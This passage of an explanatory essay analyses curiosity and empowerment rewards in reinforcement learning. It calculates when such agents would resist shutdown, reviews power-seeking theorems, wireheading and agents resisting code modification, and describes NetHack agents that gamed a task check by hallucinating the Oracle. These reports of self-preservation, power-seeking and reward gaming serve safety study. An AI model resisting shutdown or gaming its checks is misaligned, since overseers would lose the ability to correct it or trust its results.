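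Now suppose that a person asks to switch the robot off. Accepting earns an extrinsic reward of 1, once, and nothing afterwards. Staying on earns no extrinsic reward, but the robot collects its empowerment, multiplied by β, at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. Staying on in the open is therefore worth

10 × 3.70 × β = 37β

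and the robot avoids shutdown once β exceeds 1/37, or 0.027. The threshold is the same if the offer stays open, because the robot then compares one more step of empowerment with the tenth of the reward that it loses by waiting.

The robot resists shutdown without being told to protect itself, because being off is the only state on the grid that leaves it no options. The more weight it gives to future rewards, the lower the value of β at which it starts to resist. This threshold is 0.27 for a robot that counts only the next reward, and 0.0027 at a discount factor of 0.99. The designers could offer a larger reward for accepting shutdown, but they would have to know how much empowerment the robot expects to lose.

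The same formula limits how much the robot would give up to gain more power. Five choices at each of two steps make 25 possible sequences of actions, so two-step empowerment can never exceed log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The robot already has 3.70 bits on the open floor. Gaining control of anything else could add at most 0.94 bits, worth about 9β, while it would lose 37β by being off. It therefore has a much stronger reason to stay on than to gain more power. A longer horizon or a larger choice of actions raises the limit, and each further thing the robot can control independently, such as a lamp it can turn on or off, can then add a whole bit.

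A robot with a visit-count bonus behaves differently. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and the robot has visited every cell in its room 10,000 times, each step earns at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Staying on for ever is then worth less than 0.1, so the robot accepts shutdown for a reward of 1. Now suppose someone opens a door onto a long, unvisited corridor. Each new cell earns 1, which makes staying on worth up to 10, so the robot refuses shutdown until the corridor has become familiar too. If the robot could open the door itself, and its plans took account of what might lie behind it, it would have a reason to open it before accepting shutdown.

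Whether a curious agent resists shutdown also depends on the kind of curiosity it has. A robot that was rewarded for surprise and could watch a fair coin being tossed would refuse shutdown forever once β exceeded 0.1, because every toss would give it another 1 bit of surprise. If it were rewarded for information gain instead, the coin would soon give it no reason to stay on. But the curious AI that Musk proposed would have the whole universe to learn about, so even a reward that fades with familiarity would give it a reason to stay on for a very long time.

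All these robots plan perfectly and understand what the switch does, but a trained agent might do neither. If nobody could switch it off during training, it may have learned nothing about the switch, and its intrinsic reward would then be a poor predictor of what it does when it encounters one.

### Agents that rebuilt their surroundings

The robot on the grid can only move about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let empowerment-seeking agents alter their surroundings as well. They built a small world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. On each turn an agent could move in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. For each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different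 places where it could end up. It then took the action with the highest count. The agent had no task, and it did no learning because the experimenters gave it a perfect model of the world.

The same rule led agents with different bodies to behave differently. In a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases with the earth. A flying agent dug out the middle of the ground and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not get back out of a hole. The places below it still counted as reachable, so part of its empowerment came from options it never used.

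Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills any agent next to it. They set no penalty for dying, but the agents kept clear of the lava because a dead agent can't go anywhere and so has zero empowerment. When a stream of lava cut them off from the larger part of the world, nearly all of them built a bridge straight away. Each step, from picking up a block to placing it, raised their empowerment a little, so they built the bridge without planning it. In another experiment, where lava spread across the ground, some agents put down a block to stand on, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others dammed the flow. None died in about 50 trials.

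The agents' behaviour resembles the power-seeking that worries people in that they kept themselves alive, gained options and reshaped their surroundings without instructions. But their world contained nobody who could lose anything by this or who tried to switch them off. Only an agent's own location counted towards its empowerment, so it had no reason to control anything that did not affect where it could go. This result also follows fairly directly from the design, because a program that always picks whichever action leaves it the most options will gain options. The result does not show whether a network trained on an empowerment reward would learn to do the same.

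The closest thing to harm in these experiments was an agent's indifference to how its building affected others. Salge and colleagues calculated how much empowerment each of the other bodies would have had in the world an agent was building. While the climbing agent worked, the figures for the other two varied wildly, because its rule took no account of them. Salge and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unpredictable agents acted as noise and lowered the empowerment of an agent that had to deal with them. An empowerment-seeking machine would therefore have a reason to avoid unpredictable people or, if it could, make them more predictable. Other agents can also raise empowerment, since groups that coordinate have improved their empowerment overall.

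### A theorem about most goals

Bengio and others expect almost any goal to make a capable agent seek power. The best-known mathematical support comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They studied agents that follow the best possible policy in a finite, fully observable environment, and asked which actions would be best for most reward functions.

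In a simple example, an agent at a junction can take one exit to permanent shutdown or another to a hall with two rooms, either of which it can stay in for as long as it likes. The three resting places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six possible orders. A patient agent always heads for the place with reward 3. That place is shutdown in two of the six orders, so the other four favour staying on. With 1,000 resting places and no two rewards equal, only one order in 1,000 would favour shutdown.

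Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, which produces a collection they call an orbit. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. They prove that this holds when the futures the first action leaves open include a copy of those the second leaves open. Permanent shutdown leaves only one future, so agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

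They also define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent could expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total finite when the agent looks far ahead. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get shutdown's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

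This measure resembles empowerment, but the two can give different results. Empowerment depends on what the agent can reach after a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues construct two situations with equal empowerment at every horizon, but the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently in only one of them. Their own measure assigns the agent more power in that situation.

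The theorem doesn't imply that every gain in power is worthwhile. In one small environment from the same paper, the action that led to a power of 3/4 was optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and an alternative that led to a power of 2/3 was optimal otherwise. The paper also cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and extends the argument to a wide range of decision-making procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the argument to trained agents, but only insofar as they optimise the reward used in their training.

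### Why an intrinsic reward is not a random goal

Even if most reward functions favour power, it doesn't follow that curiosity probably does. That inference would be reasonable if curiosity were a random draw from an orbit, but designers choose an intrinsic reward for its relation to the environment, and shuffling the rewards destroys that relation.

Shuffling the empowerment rewards on the grid would mostly produce functions that reward the robot for standing in arbitrary cells, and some would give it 3.70 bits for being off. None of these would be empowerment. Empowerment is zero when the robot is off and highest where it has the most options, so an agent that seeks it avoids shutdown whether or not most other agents would, and the theorem adds little in this case.

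The theorem doesn't apply directly to a visit-count bonus, because it assumes that each state has a fixed reward, and the bonus for a cell shrinks every time the agent goes there. If the visit counts were made part of the state, the number of states would grow without limit, and nearly every shuffle of the rewards would produce something other than a novelty bonus. A result about most of these shuffled rewards therefore wouldn't show how novelty-seeking agents behave.

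A simpler argument suggests that curious agents will show some self-preservation. Turner and colleagues note that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent collect curiosity rewards, just as it helps the agent finish the game. This argument is about the curiosity reward specifically, so it doesn't depend on a claim about most rewards. It stops applying when the curiosity reward runs out.

### From wanting options to taking power

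David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

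Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power doesn't establish that an agent would seek it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he applies this to Turner's theorem. Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall short of disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also objects that the theorem treats all shuffles of a reward alike, although designers use their judgement to pick one. Turner and colleagues had granted part of this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that this may be hard.

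Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited conclusion. If one assumes little about an agent's designers, it follows only that the agent will tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, because it would then have fewer others to interact with.

Much of this criticism does not apply to an agent whose only reward is empowerment. It has no concern for fairness or for other people that would stop it from robbing the bank. Its designers did use judgement, but only to choose a reward for having options. Gallow's point about keeping people around still applies, but it would not protect people very well, because an agent could value their presence for the options they provided while leaving them few of their own. Thorstad's distinction matters more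 when empowerment is one term among several. With β at 0.03, the robot on the grid would refuse shutdown, but a task penalty of 0.3 would be enough to stop it seeking extra control, since the most it could gain that way is worth 0.28.

Thorstad also argues that advanced systems understand morality better than simple reinforcement learners do. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models do not take a badly stated goal literally, but an answer to a question doesn't show what a model would do as an agent after training on a reward for control. The empowerment formula itself contains no term for harm.

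Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the original idea. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step and considers agents with any preferences over final outcomes, provided they maximise expected utility. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, access to a laboratory and access to a shipyard open up different futures, and neither is better for every goal. The prediction is stronger for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the agent's goal.

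Empowerment fills the gap that Tarsney identifies. Its formula gives the laboratory and the shipyard each a number of bits, so an observer who knew the agent's horizon and model of the world could predict which it would choose. A curious agent would instead choose whichever place it expected to learn more from, even if that place gave it less control.

### Does every ideal agent maximise empowerment?

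*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an ideal learning agent maximises empowerment simply by learning to act well, and would seek power even where this brought no extra reward. If so, designers could not avoid power-seeking just by leaving out an empowerment reward.

Their starting point is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the exhaustive search with predictions of its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi give it this rule: take the action a with the highest value of

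Q(a) − λ · ln [π*(a)/ζ(a)]

Q(a) is the reward the agent expects after action a, π*(a) is the probability that the best policy takes a, and ζ(a) is the probability that the agent's current mixture of policies takes it. λ sets the weight of the second term, which is meant to draw the agent towards the best policy.

They then turn to variational empowerment, a way of estimating empowerment when the exact figure is too hard to compute. They show that it splits into two parts:

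E = I − D

I is the mutual information between actions and results. D is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best policy and the agent's policy, and is never negative. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and E rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent learning to act optimally is also maximising its empowerment.

This step is invalid because an agent's estimate of its empowerment can improve without its empowerment increasing. Suppose the robot sits in its corner with 2.58 bits of empowerment and D is 0.5, so the estimate is 2.08. Learning removes the error and the estimate rises to 2.58, but the robot is still in the corner. To get 3.70 bits it would have to move into the open, and reducing D gives it no reason to do so.

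The quantity I also differs from empowerment as the paper uses the term. Empowerment takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, whereas the actions in the paper's derivation come from the best policy, which is what the agent would do. If that policy always picks one particular action in a predictable world, the result reveals nothing new about the action, so I is zero, even in the middle of the open floor. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that when the best policy is deterministic, the extra term can drop out of the choice of action, leaving an agent that simply maximises expected reward.

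The same chain of reasoning has smaller problems. When λ is positive, the rule pushes the agent away from the best policy. For example, two actions might have equal expected reward, with the best policy taking them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the agent's own mixture taking them equally often. The extra term is then −0.59 for the first action and +1.61 for the second, so the agent picks the second, which the best policy mostly avoids. The appendix also writes λ as positive in one place and negative in another. Finally, the convergence result behind the argument is about expected reward. Two agents can expect the same reward and still choose differently between equally good actions, so the result doesn't force D to zero.

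The concern still holds in the simpler case of an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus. As Hayashi and Takahashi say, such an agent would choose whichever of two equally rewarding regions gave it more control. They treat this as a result about curiosity too and extend the warning to an AI scientist that seeks only truth. But an agent can gain knowledge without gaining control. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the mode that answered the question left the agent with nothing to control. If a truth-seeking AI did gather resources, it would do so to learn, and it would lose that motive once there was nothing left to find out.

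### Curious agents that could deceive themselves

A reward-driven agent might not need much of the world if it could control its own inputs. Tampering with a reward signal, or with the inputs that determine it, is known as wireheading. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which ideal agents would do it. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them, and compared four kinds of agent:

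| Agent | What it maximises | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its observations | Yes, it sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, it fakes the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes, it feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | No, it would learn too little |

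They also calculate when the reinforcement learner would start using the box. If its average reward in the real world is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, it starts by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the program that runs there, while the world outside can still surprise it.

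This favours curiosity, with some qualifications. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the condition that the box must be unable to generate every observation at random with equal probability. A box that could do so would be a noisy television under the agent's control. The prediction-seeker's behaviour is a stark version of the worry that a system rewarded for accuracy will make its world easier to predict.

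An agent that avoids deceiving itself can still have a motive to survive. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so something outside the agent could change or disable it. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can give itself maximum reward forever as long as nobody interferes. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeking agent does not aim only to survive, because survival alone teaches it nothing, but it must also prevent changes to its code to keep learning. Ideal curiosity therefore gives an agent a better reason to attend to the real world, but the agent still has a reason to resist modification.

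### Thorough exploration and self-destruction

The knowledge-seeker would protect itself in order to learn, but an agent that explores thoroughly enough will eventually do things that destroy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents with strong asymptotic optimality. This is a guarantee that, in any computable environment, the agent's behaviour will eventually become as good as possible from the position it has reached.

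That guarantee forces the agent to keep trying things. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times without benefit and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximum reward for ever after the eleventh press. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this one. The same reasoning applies after a hundred presses or a million, so the agent returns to the button infinitely often, perhaps at longer and longer intervals. Cohen and colleagues prove that it also returns infinitely often to every computable course of action, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

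If one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself by any action would have lost a great many abilities. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost maximum reward for ever, but the agents of this kind that the paper examines end up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

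*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that is curious in the sense that it explores more often the more information it expects to gain. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring for good.

AIXI, by contrast, may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 but may switch permanently to paying 1 at an unknown time. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the action that pays 0.5. It gives up the guarantee of eventually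 finding the best behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

A thorough explorer doesn't try to avoid shutdown as the empowerment-seeking robot does, since it will eventually try the off switch too. But the theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. If a thorough explorer keeps having a real chance of disabling its overseers or starting a fire, it will eventually do that too, even without seeking power. The proof assumes unlimited time and doesn't limit how long this takes, so it can't show that a real system would reach this point in its working life. It does show that rewarding an agent for learning doesn't by itself prevent dangerous experiments.

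Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trusted person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. Information gain still guides when to explore, but the mentor decides what to try, so the scheme's safety depends on the mentor's judgement.

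### An experiment that would settle the question

To settle the question for trained agents, researchers would need to measure how much task reward the agents give up for control that the task does not require. They could train otherwise identical agents on the task reward alone and on the task reward plus a bonus based on visit counts, surprise, learning progress, information gain or empowerment, each at several values of β. The test world would contain an off switch, spare resources, and a second agent standing in for a person, whose options shrink when the first agent takes more than it needs. The second agent is needed because gaining power in an otherwise empty world harms nobody, and because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, theory does not yet explain when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

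Some trials would need to offer control that teaches the agent nothing new, and others would need to offer knowledge that brings no control. Otherwise an agent that collects tools to learn would look the same as one that collects them for the options they give. The experimenters would also need to repeat the trials after removing the intrinsic reward, to find out whether the trained agent still seeks knowledge or control.

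The grid example implies that agents with an empowerment reward should keep making sacrifices to avoid shutdown even in a world they know completely, and make larger ones as β and their foresight increase. Agents rewarded for visit counts, learning progress or information gain should stop making them once the world is familiar, and start again when something new appears. If they stopped, curiosity would be the kind of exception that Musk's proposal needs, at least until something new appeared. If they kept making sacrifices for control from which they learned nothing, trained agents as well as ideal ones would support Bengio's expectation.

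## Do agents chase exploration rewards at the expense of the task?

Agents sometimes neglect a task for an exploration reward, most clearly when that reward never runs out. In a 2025 comparison on small maps, however, exploration rewards helped more often than they hurt, and some of the odd behaviour probably came from unfinished training. The cause matters for safety because better training will make the neglect worse if neglecting the task earns the highest combined reward, r_ext + β · r_int. If the combined reward still favours the task and the agent hasn't yet learned to do it, better training should help.

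### The noisy television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the noisy-TV thought experiment in a virtual maze with nine rooms. The agent started at one end and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. Agents with no other reward never found that room, but agents that also received a bonus for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an extra action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

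The surprise formula keeps rewarding the agent for changing channels because even a perfect model can't predict which channel will come up next. With eight equally likely channels, every press earns −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Weighted by β and discounted by 0.9 per step, an endless series of presses is worth 30β. A goal ten steps away with a reward of 1 is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If nothing on the way to the goal is surprising, the agent gets more reward by staying with the television once β exceeds 0.35/30, or about 0.012. Below that value, the television can still distract an agent that is learning, but not one that has learned to weigh the two rewards correctly.

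Randomness in a video game can distract a surprise-driven agent even if no one adds a noisy television. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also trained a surprise-driven agent on Montezuma's Revenge, with the game repeating the agent's previous action at random moments. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, and it went back and forth across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation.

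### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation avoids this trap, but its agent behaved oddly in another way, which Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls". The agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that kept disappearing. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the predictor network rarely trains on them and its error, which is the exploration bonus, stays high.

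Counting the bonus across games may also have contributed, because a death did not end the agent's stream of intrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues compare this to a player who tries a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room and accepts that she will probably have to start again. An agent that lost all future bonuses when it died would have had more reason to avoid the skulls.

This is a weaker example of neglect than the television, because the agent usually began dancing after it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably. Its error on skulls should also fall as it trains on more of them. Still, a robot that took up risky behaviour whenever it finished its work would be a hazard.

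Curiosity often leads an agent to do the task without being told what the task is. In the large-scale study, agents trained on surprise alone, without access to the score, collected more points than an agent acting at random in about three-quarters of 48 Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put new things where the points are. In games where novelty didn't lead to points, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, they kept up longer and longer rallies instead of trying to win, until the game software broke down.

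### Three bonuses on five maps

An agent's score doesn't show how a bonus has changed its behaviour, so in *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared where agents went as well as how much reward they earned. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only nearby squares and earns a single reward for finishing, which is larger the sooner it finishes. Many earlier experiments used worlds that agents could not learn without a bonus, which left no normal behaviour to compare against. The team looked for maps that an agent could learn without a bonus, although one of the five proved too hard.

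The study tested three bonuses: one based on visit counts ("state count" in the tables below), one based on prediction error ("curiosity"), and maximum entropy, which rewards randomness in the agent's choices.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times on each map, along with a baseline agent that had no bonus. They chose β by hand for every combination.

| Map | Task | Without a bonus | With a bonus |
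|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | All three found the top reward sooner, but maximum entropy still failed in 2 runs |
| Empty-16x16 | Cross an empty room | Learned | State count and maximum entropy learned slightly sooner, curiosity did not |
| FourRooms | Find a goal in one of four rooms | Higher average reward than any of the three bonuses | State count slightly worse, the others worse still |
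| RedBlueDoors-8x8 | Open a red door, then a blue one | Failed in 2 of 10 runs | State count and curiosity learned in all 10, maximum entropy learned a poor policy |
| DoorKey-16x16 | As DoorKey-8x8, but larger | Never learned | State count learned in 4 of 10 runs, the others never did |

Exploration bonuses clearly lowered task reward on FourRooms. The maximum-entropy and curiosity agents spent much of their training searching the first room and its neighbours, and the maximum-entropy agent was still searching rooms too thoroughly when training ended. The state-count bonus got agents out of the first room early, which may explain why it did less harm. On the large DoorKey map, though, no agent learned the task without the state-count bonus.

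To compare behaviour, the researchers ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten random layouts and counted its visits to every square. They then calculated

divergence = (1/5000) · Σ |S − S′|

where S and S′ are the visits that the bonus agent and the baseline agent made to a square, and the sum covers all the squares. A score of 0 means that the two agents spent the same amount of time on every square, and a score of 2 means that they had no square in common. Half the score is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. The study omits the large DoorKey map from this comparison, because most agents had not learned it.

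| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors-8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The curiosity agent on DoorKey therefore spent about 15 per cent of its time in different places from the baseline, and the maximum-entropy agent on RedBlueDoors about half. However, the paper doesn't report how much two baseline agents differ. Training involves a lot of chance, and on two of these maps the baseline failed in two runs out of ten. A baseline agent that learned the task and one that didn't would probably also have a high divergence, so we can't tell how much of any figure in the table is due to the bonus.

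The highest figure in the table is for the maximum-entropy bonus on RedBlueDoors, which had a β of 0.000001. A choice among six actions can contain at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of randomness. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward given at every step is worth 100 times as much in total, so the whole bonus could never be worth more than about 0.0003, while finishing the task quickly is worth close to 1. The baseline's own training also encouraged randomness, with a weight 500 times as large. The agent therefore cannot have done badly because neglecting the task earned more reward. The bonus may have affected it early in training, before it had found any task reward, or the ten runs may have gone worse by chance.

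A high divergence isn't necessarily bad either. The maximum-entropy agent had a divergence of 0.77 on the empty map because it followed a nearly ideal route while the baseline wandered between several. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged from maps of where the agents spent their time that bonuses mostly brought the agents closer to the best behaviour. The agents may also have had little time to learn. The paper gives the length of training as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places, and its listed settings (16 copies of the game, 128 frames a round and 1,000 rounds) multiply to 2.05 million.

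### A bonus that helped an agent cheat

An intrinsic reward can also make an agent better at exploiting flaws in the task reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, asked which it preferred, and trained a small network to predict its preferences. The bonus for a message m was

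r_int = r_φ(m) / N(m)^k if r_φ(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r_φ(m) is the network's score for the message and N(m) is how many times it has appeared in the current game. The exponent k reduces the reward for repeated messages, and the threshold ε removes low scores, which are often noise. Unlike a pure novelty bonus, this reward reflects some of Llama 2's common sense. Llama 2 preferred messages such as the one announcing that a door has opened, so the agent earned a reward for opening doors before it knew what was behind them.

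In NetHack, agents trained on the bonus alone scored higher and survived longer than agents trained on the score itself. A problem appeared in a task that gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on both the bonus and the task reward earned the task reward in about 30 per cent of games, but they almost never left the first level.

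The agents had found a way to hallucinate the Oracle. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near other monsters without attacking them until one happened to look like the Oracle. The software only checked what the nearby character looked like, so it counted this as a success. This is a real example of the delusion box that Ring and Orseau imagined, since the agent earned its reward by corrupting its own observations.

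Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward seemed harmless when they used it alone. Agents trained only on the task reward never discovered the trick. The flaw existed without the bonus, but apparently only agents that had learned survival skills from the bonus could reach it. Testing the two rewards separately would have missed the problem.

The outcome also depended on small details. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with nearly the same meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Agents also did well, though less often, when success counted only if they weren't hallucinating. The same kind of bonus could therefore support the intended behaviour, and the important fix was to the task reward.

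### Perfect bonus-seekers that learn too little

Some bonuses don't reward useful exploration. Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine has no task reward and no learning algorithm, so it isolates the effect of the bonus. The agent chooses once between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, while play keeps the display on. Steps then alternate between the display and the alarm, and in play mode the display shows one of two digits in one of two equally likely colours. Bonuses based on surprise, visit counts and empowerment all favour play, for different reasons.

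An agent rewarded for surprise earns 2 bits from its first observation whether it inspects or plays. Inspection reveals the answer about the alarm and a random colour, each worth 1 bit, and play shows one of four equally likely combinations. Afterwards, the random colours in play mode earn another bit at every display step, while the dark display earns nothing. The agent therefore does better to play at every discount factor below 1.

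With a visit-count bonus, an agent that inspects sees the same blank observation nearly every time, so its bonus shrinks quickly. Over 64 steps it can collect a total bonus of at most about 16. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the button for the second digit spreads its observations over more labels and collects about 23.

Control of the digit adds 1 bit of empowerment at each display step and none at each alarm step, so an agent that inspects permanently loses an average of half a bit per step.

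**Information gain.** The agent learns nothing from the random colours. It can learn 1 bit about whether the alarm will ring and, on average, 1 bit about when. Inspection reveals the first bit immediately, so an agent rewarded for information gain prefers to inspect if it discounts future rewards or has a deadline. An agent with neither would be indifferent, because if it kept watching, it would eventually hear the alarm or become almost certain that the alarm would never ring, and so gain the same 2 bits.

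A slightly different measure of learning, the total change in probabilities Σ |p − q|, can reward an agent more for learning less. Suppose an agent can either see four hidden coin tosses at once or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits for seeing all four and 3 bits for seeing three. Under the total-change measure, seeing all four at once moves the true combination's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Seeing three separately gives a reward of 1 each time, or 3 in total. The agent therefore chooses to see only three, because several small changes in probability earn more than a single large one. Viteri and colleagues found that a reward for squared changes in probability passes both tests.

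Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain such failures by comparing a bonus with the value of information, which they define as the extra reward an ideal agent could expect to earn because of what it has learned. Television static produces high prediction error but has no value of this kind. A dead end in a maze has some value even if it is empty, because ruling it out leaves less to search. By this standard, inspecting the alarm has value only if some task depends on the answer. Viteri and colleagues compare what agents could find out, whether or not anyone needs to know it. Their results show that an agent can maximise its bonus and still miss the most informative action, but whether this hurts its performance depends on the task.

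### Paying a bonus and taking it back

One way to stop a bonus from competing with a task is to ensure that it cancels out. The idea predates modern curiosity bonuses. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount the case of a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned something on each approach and lost nothing by riding away again. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that prevents this. The designers give each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for moving from s to s′ with

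F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose one room has a potential of 0 and the next has 10, with γ = 0.9. Entering the second room earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns a total of 0.

The same cancellation works for any route. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

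The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent can't change Φ(s_0), the potential of its starting state. The other term shrinks to zero if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designers can set the final potential to zero. In both cases, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so whichever policy was best before is still best.

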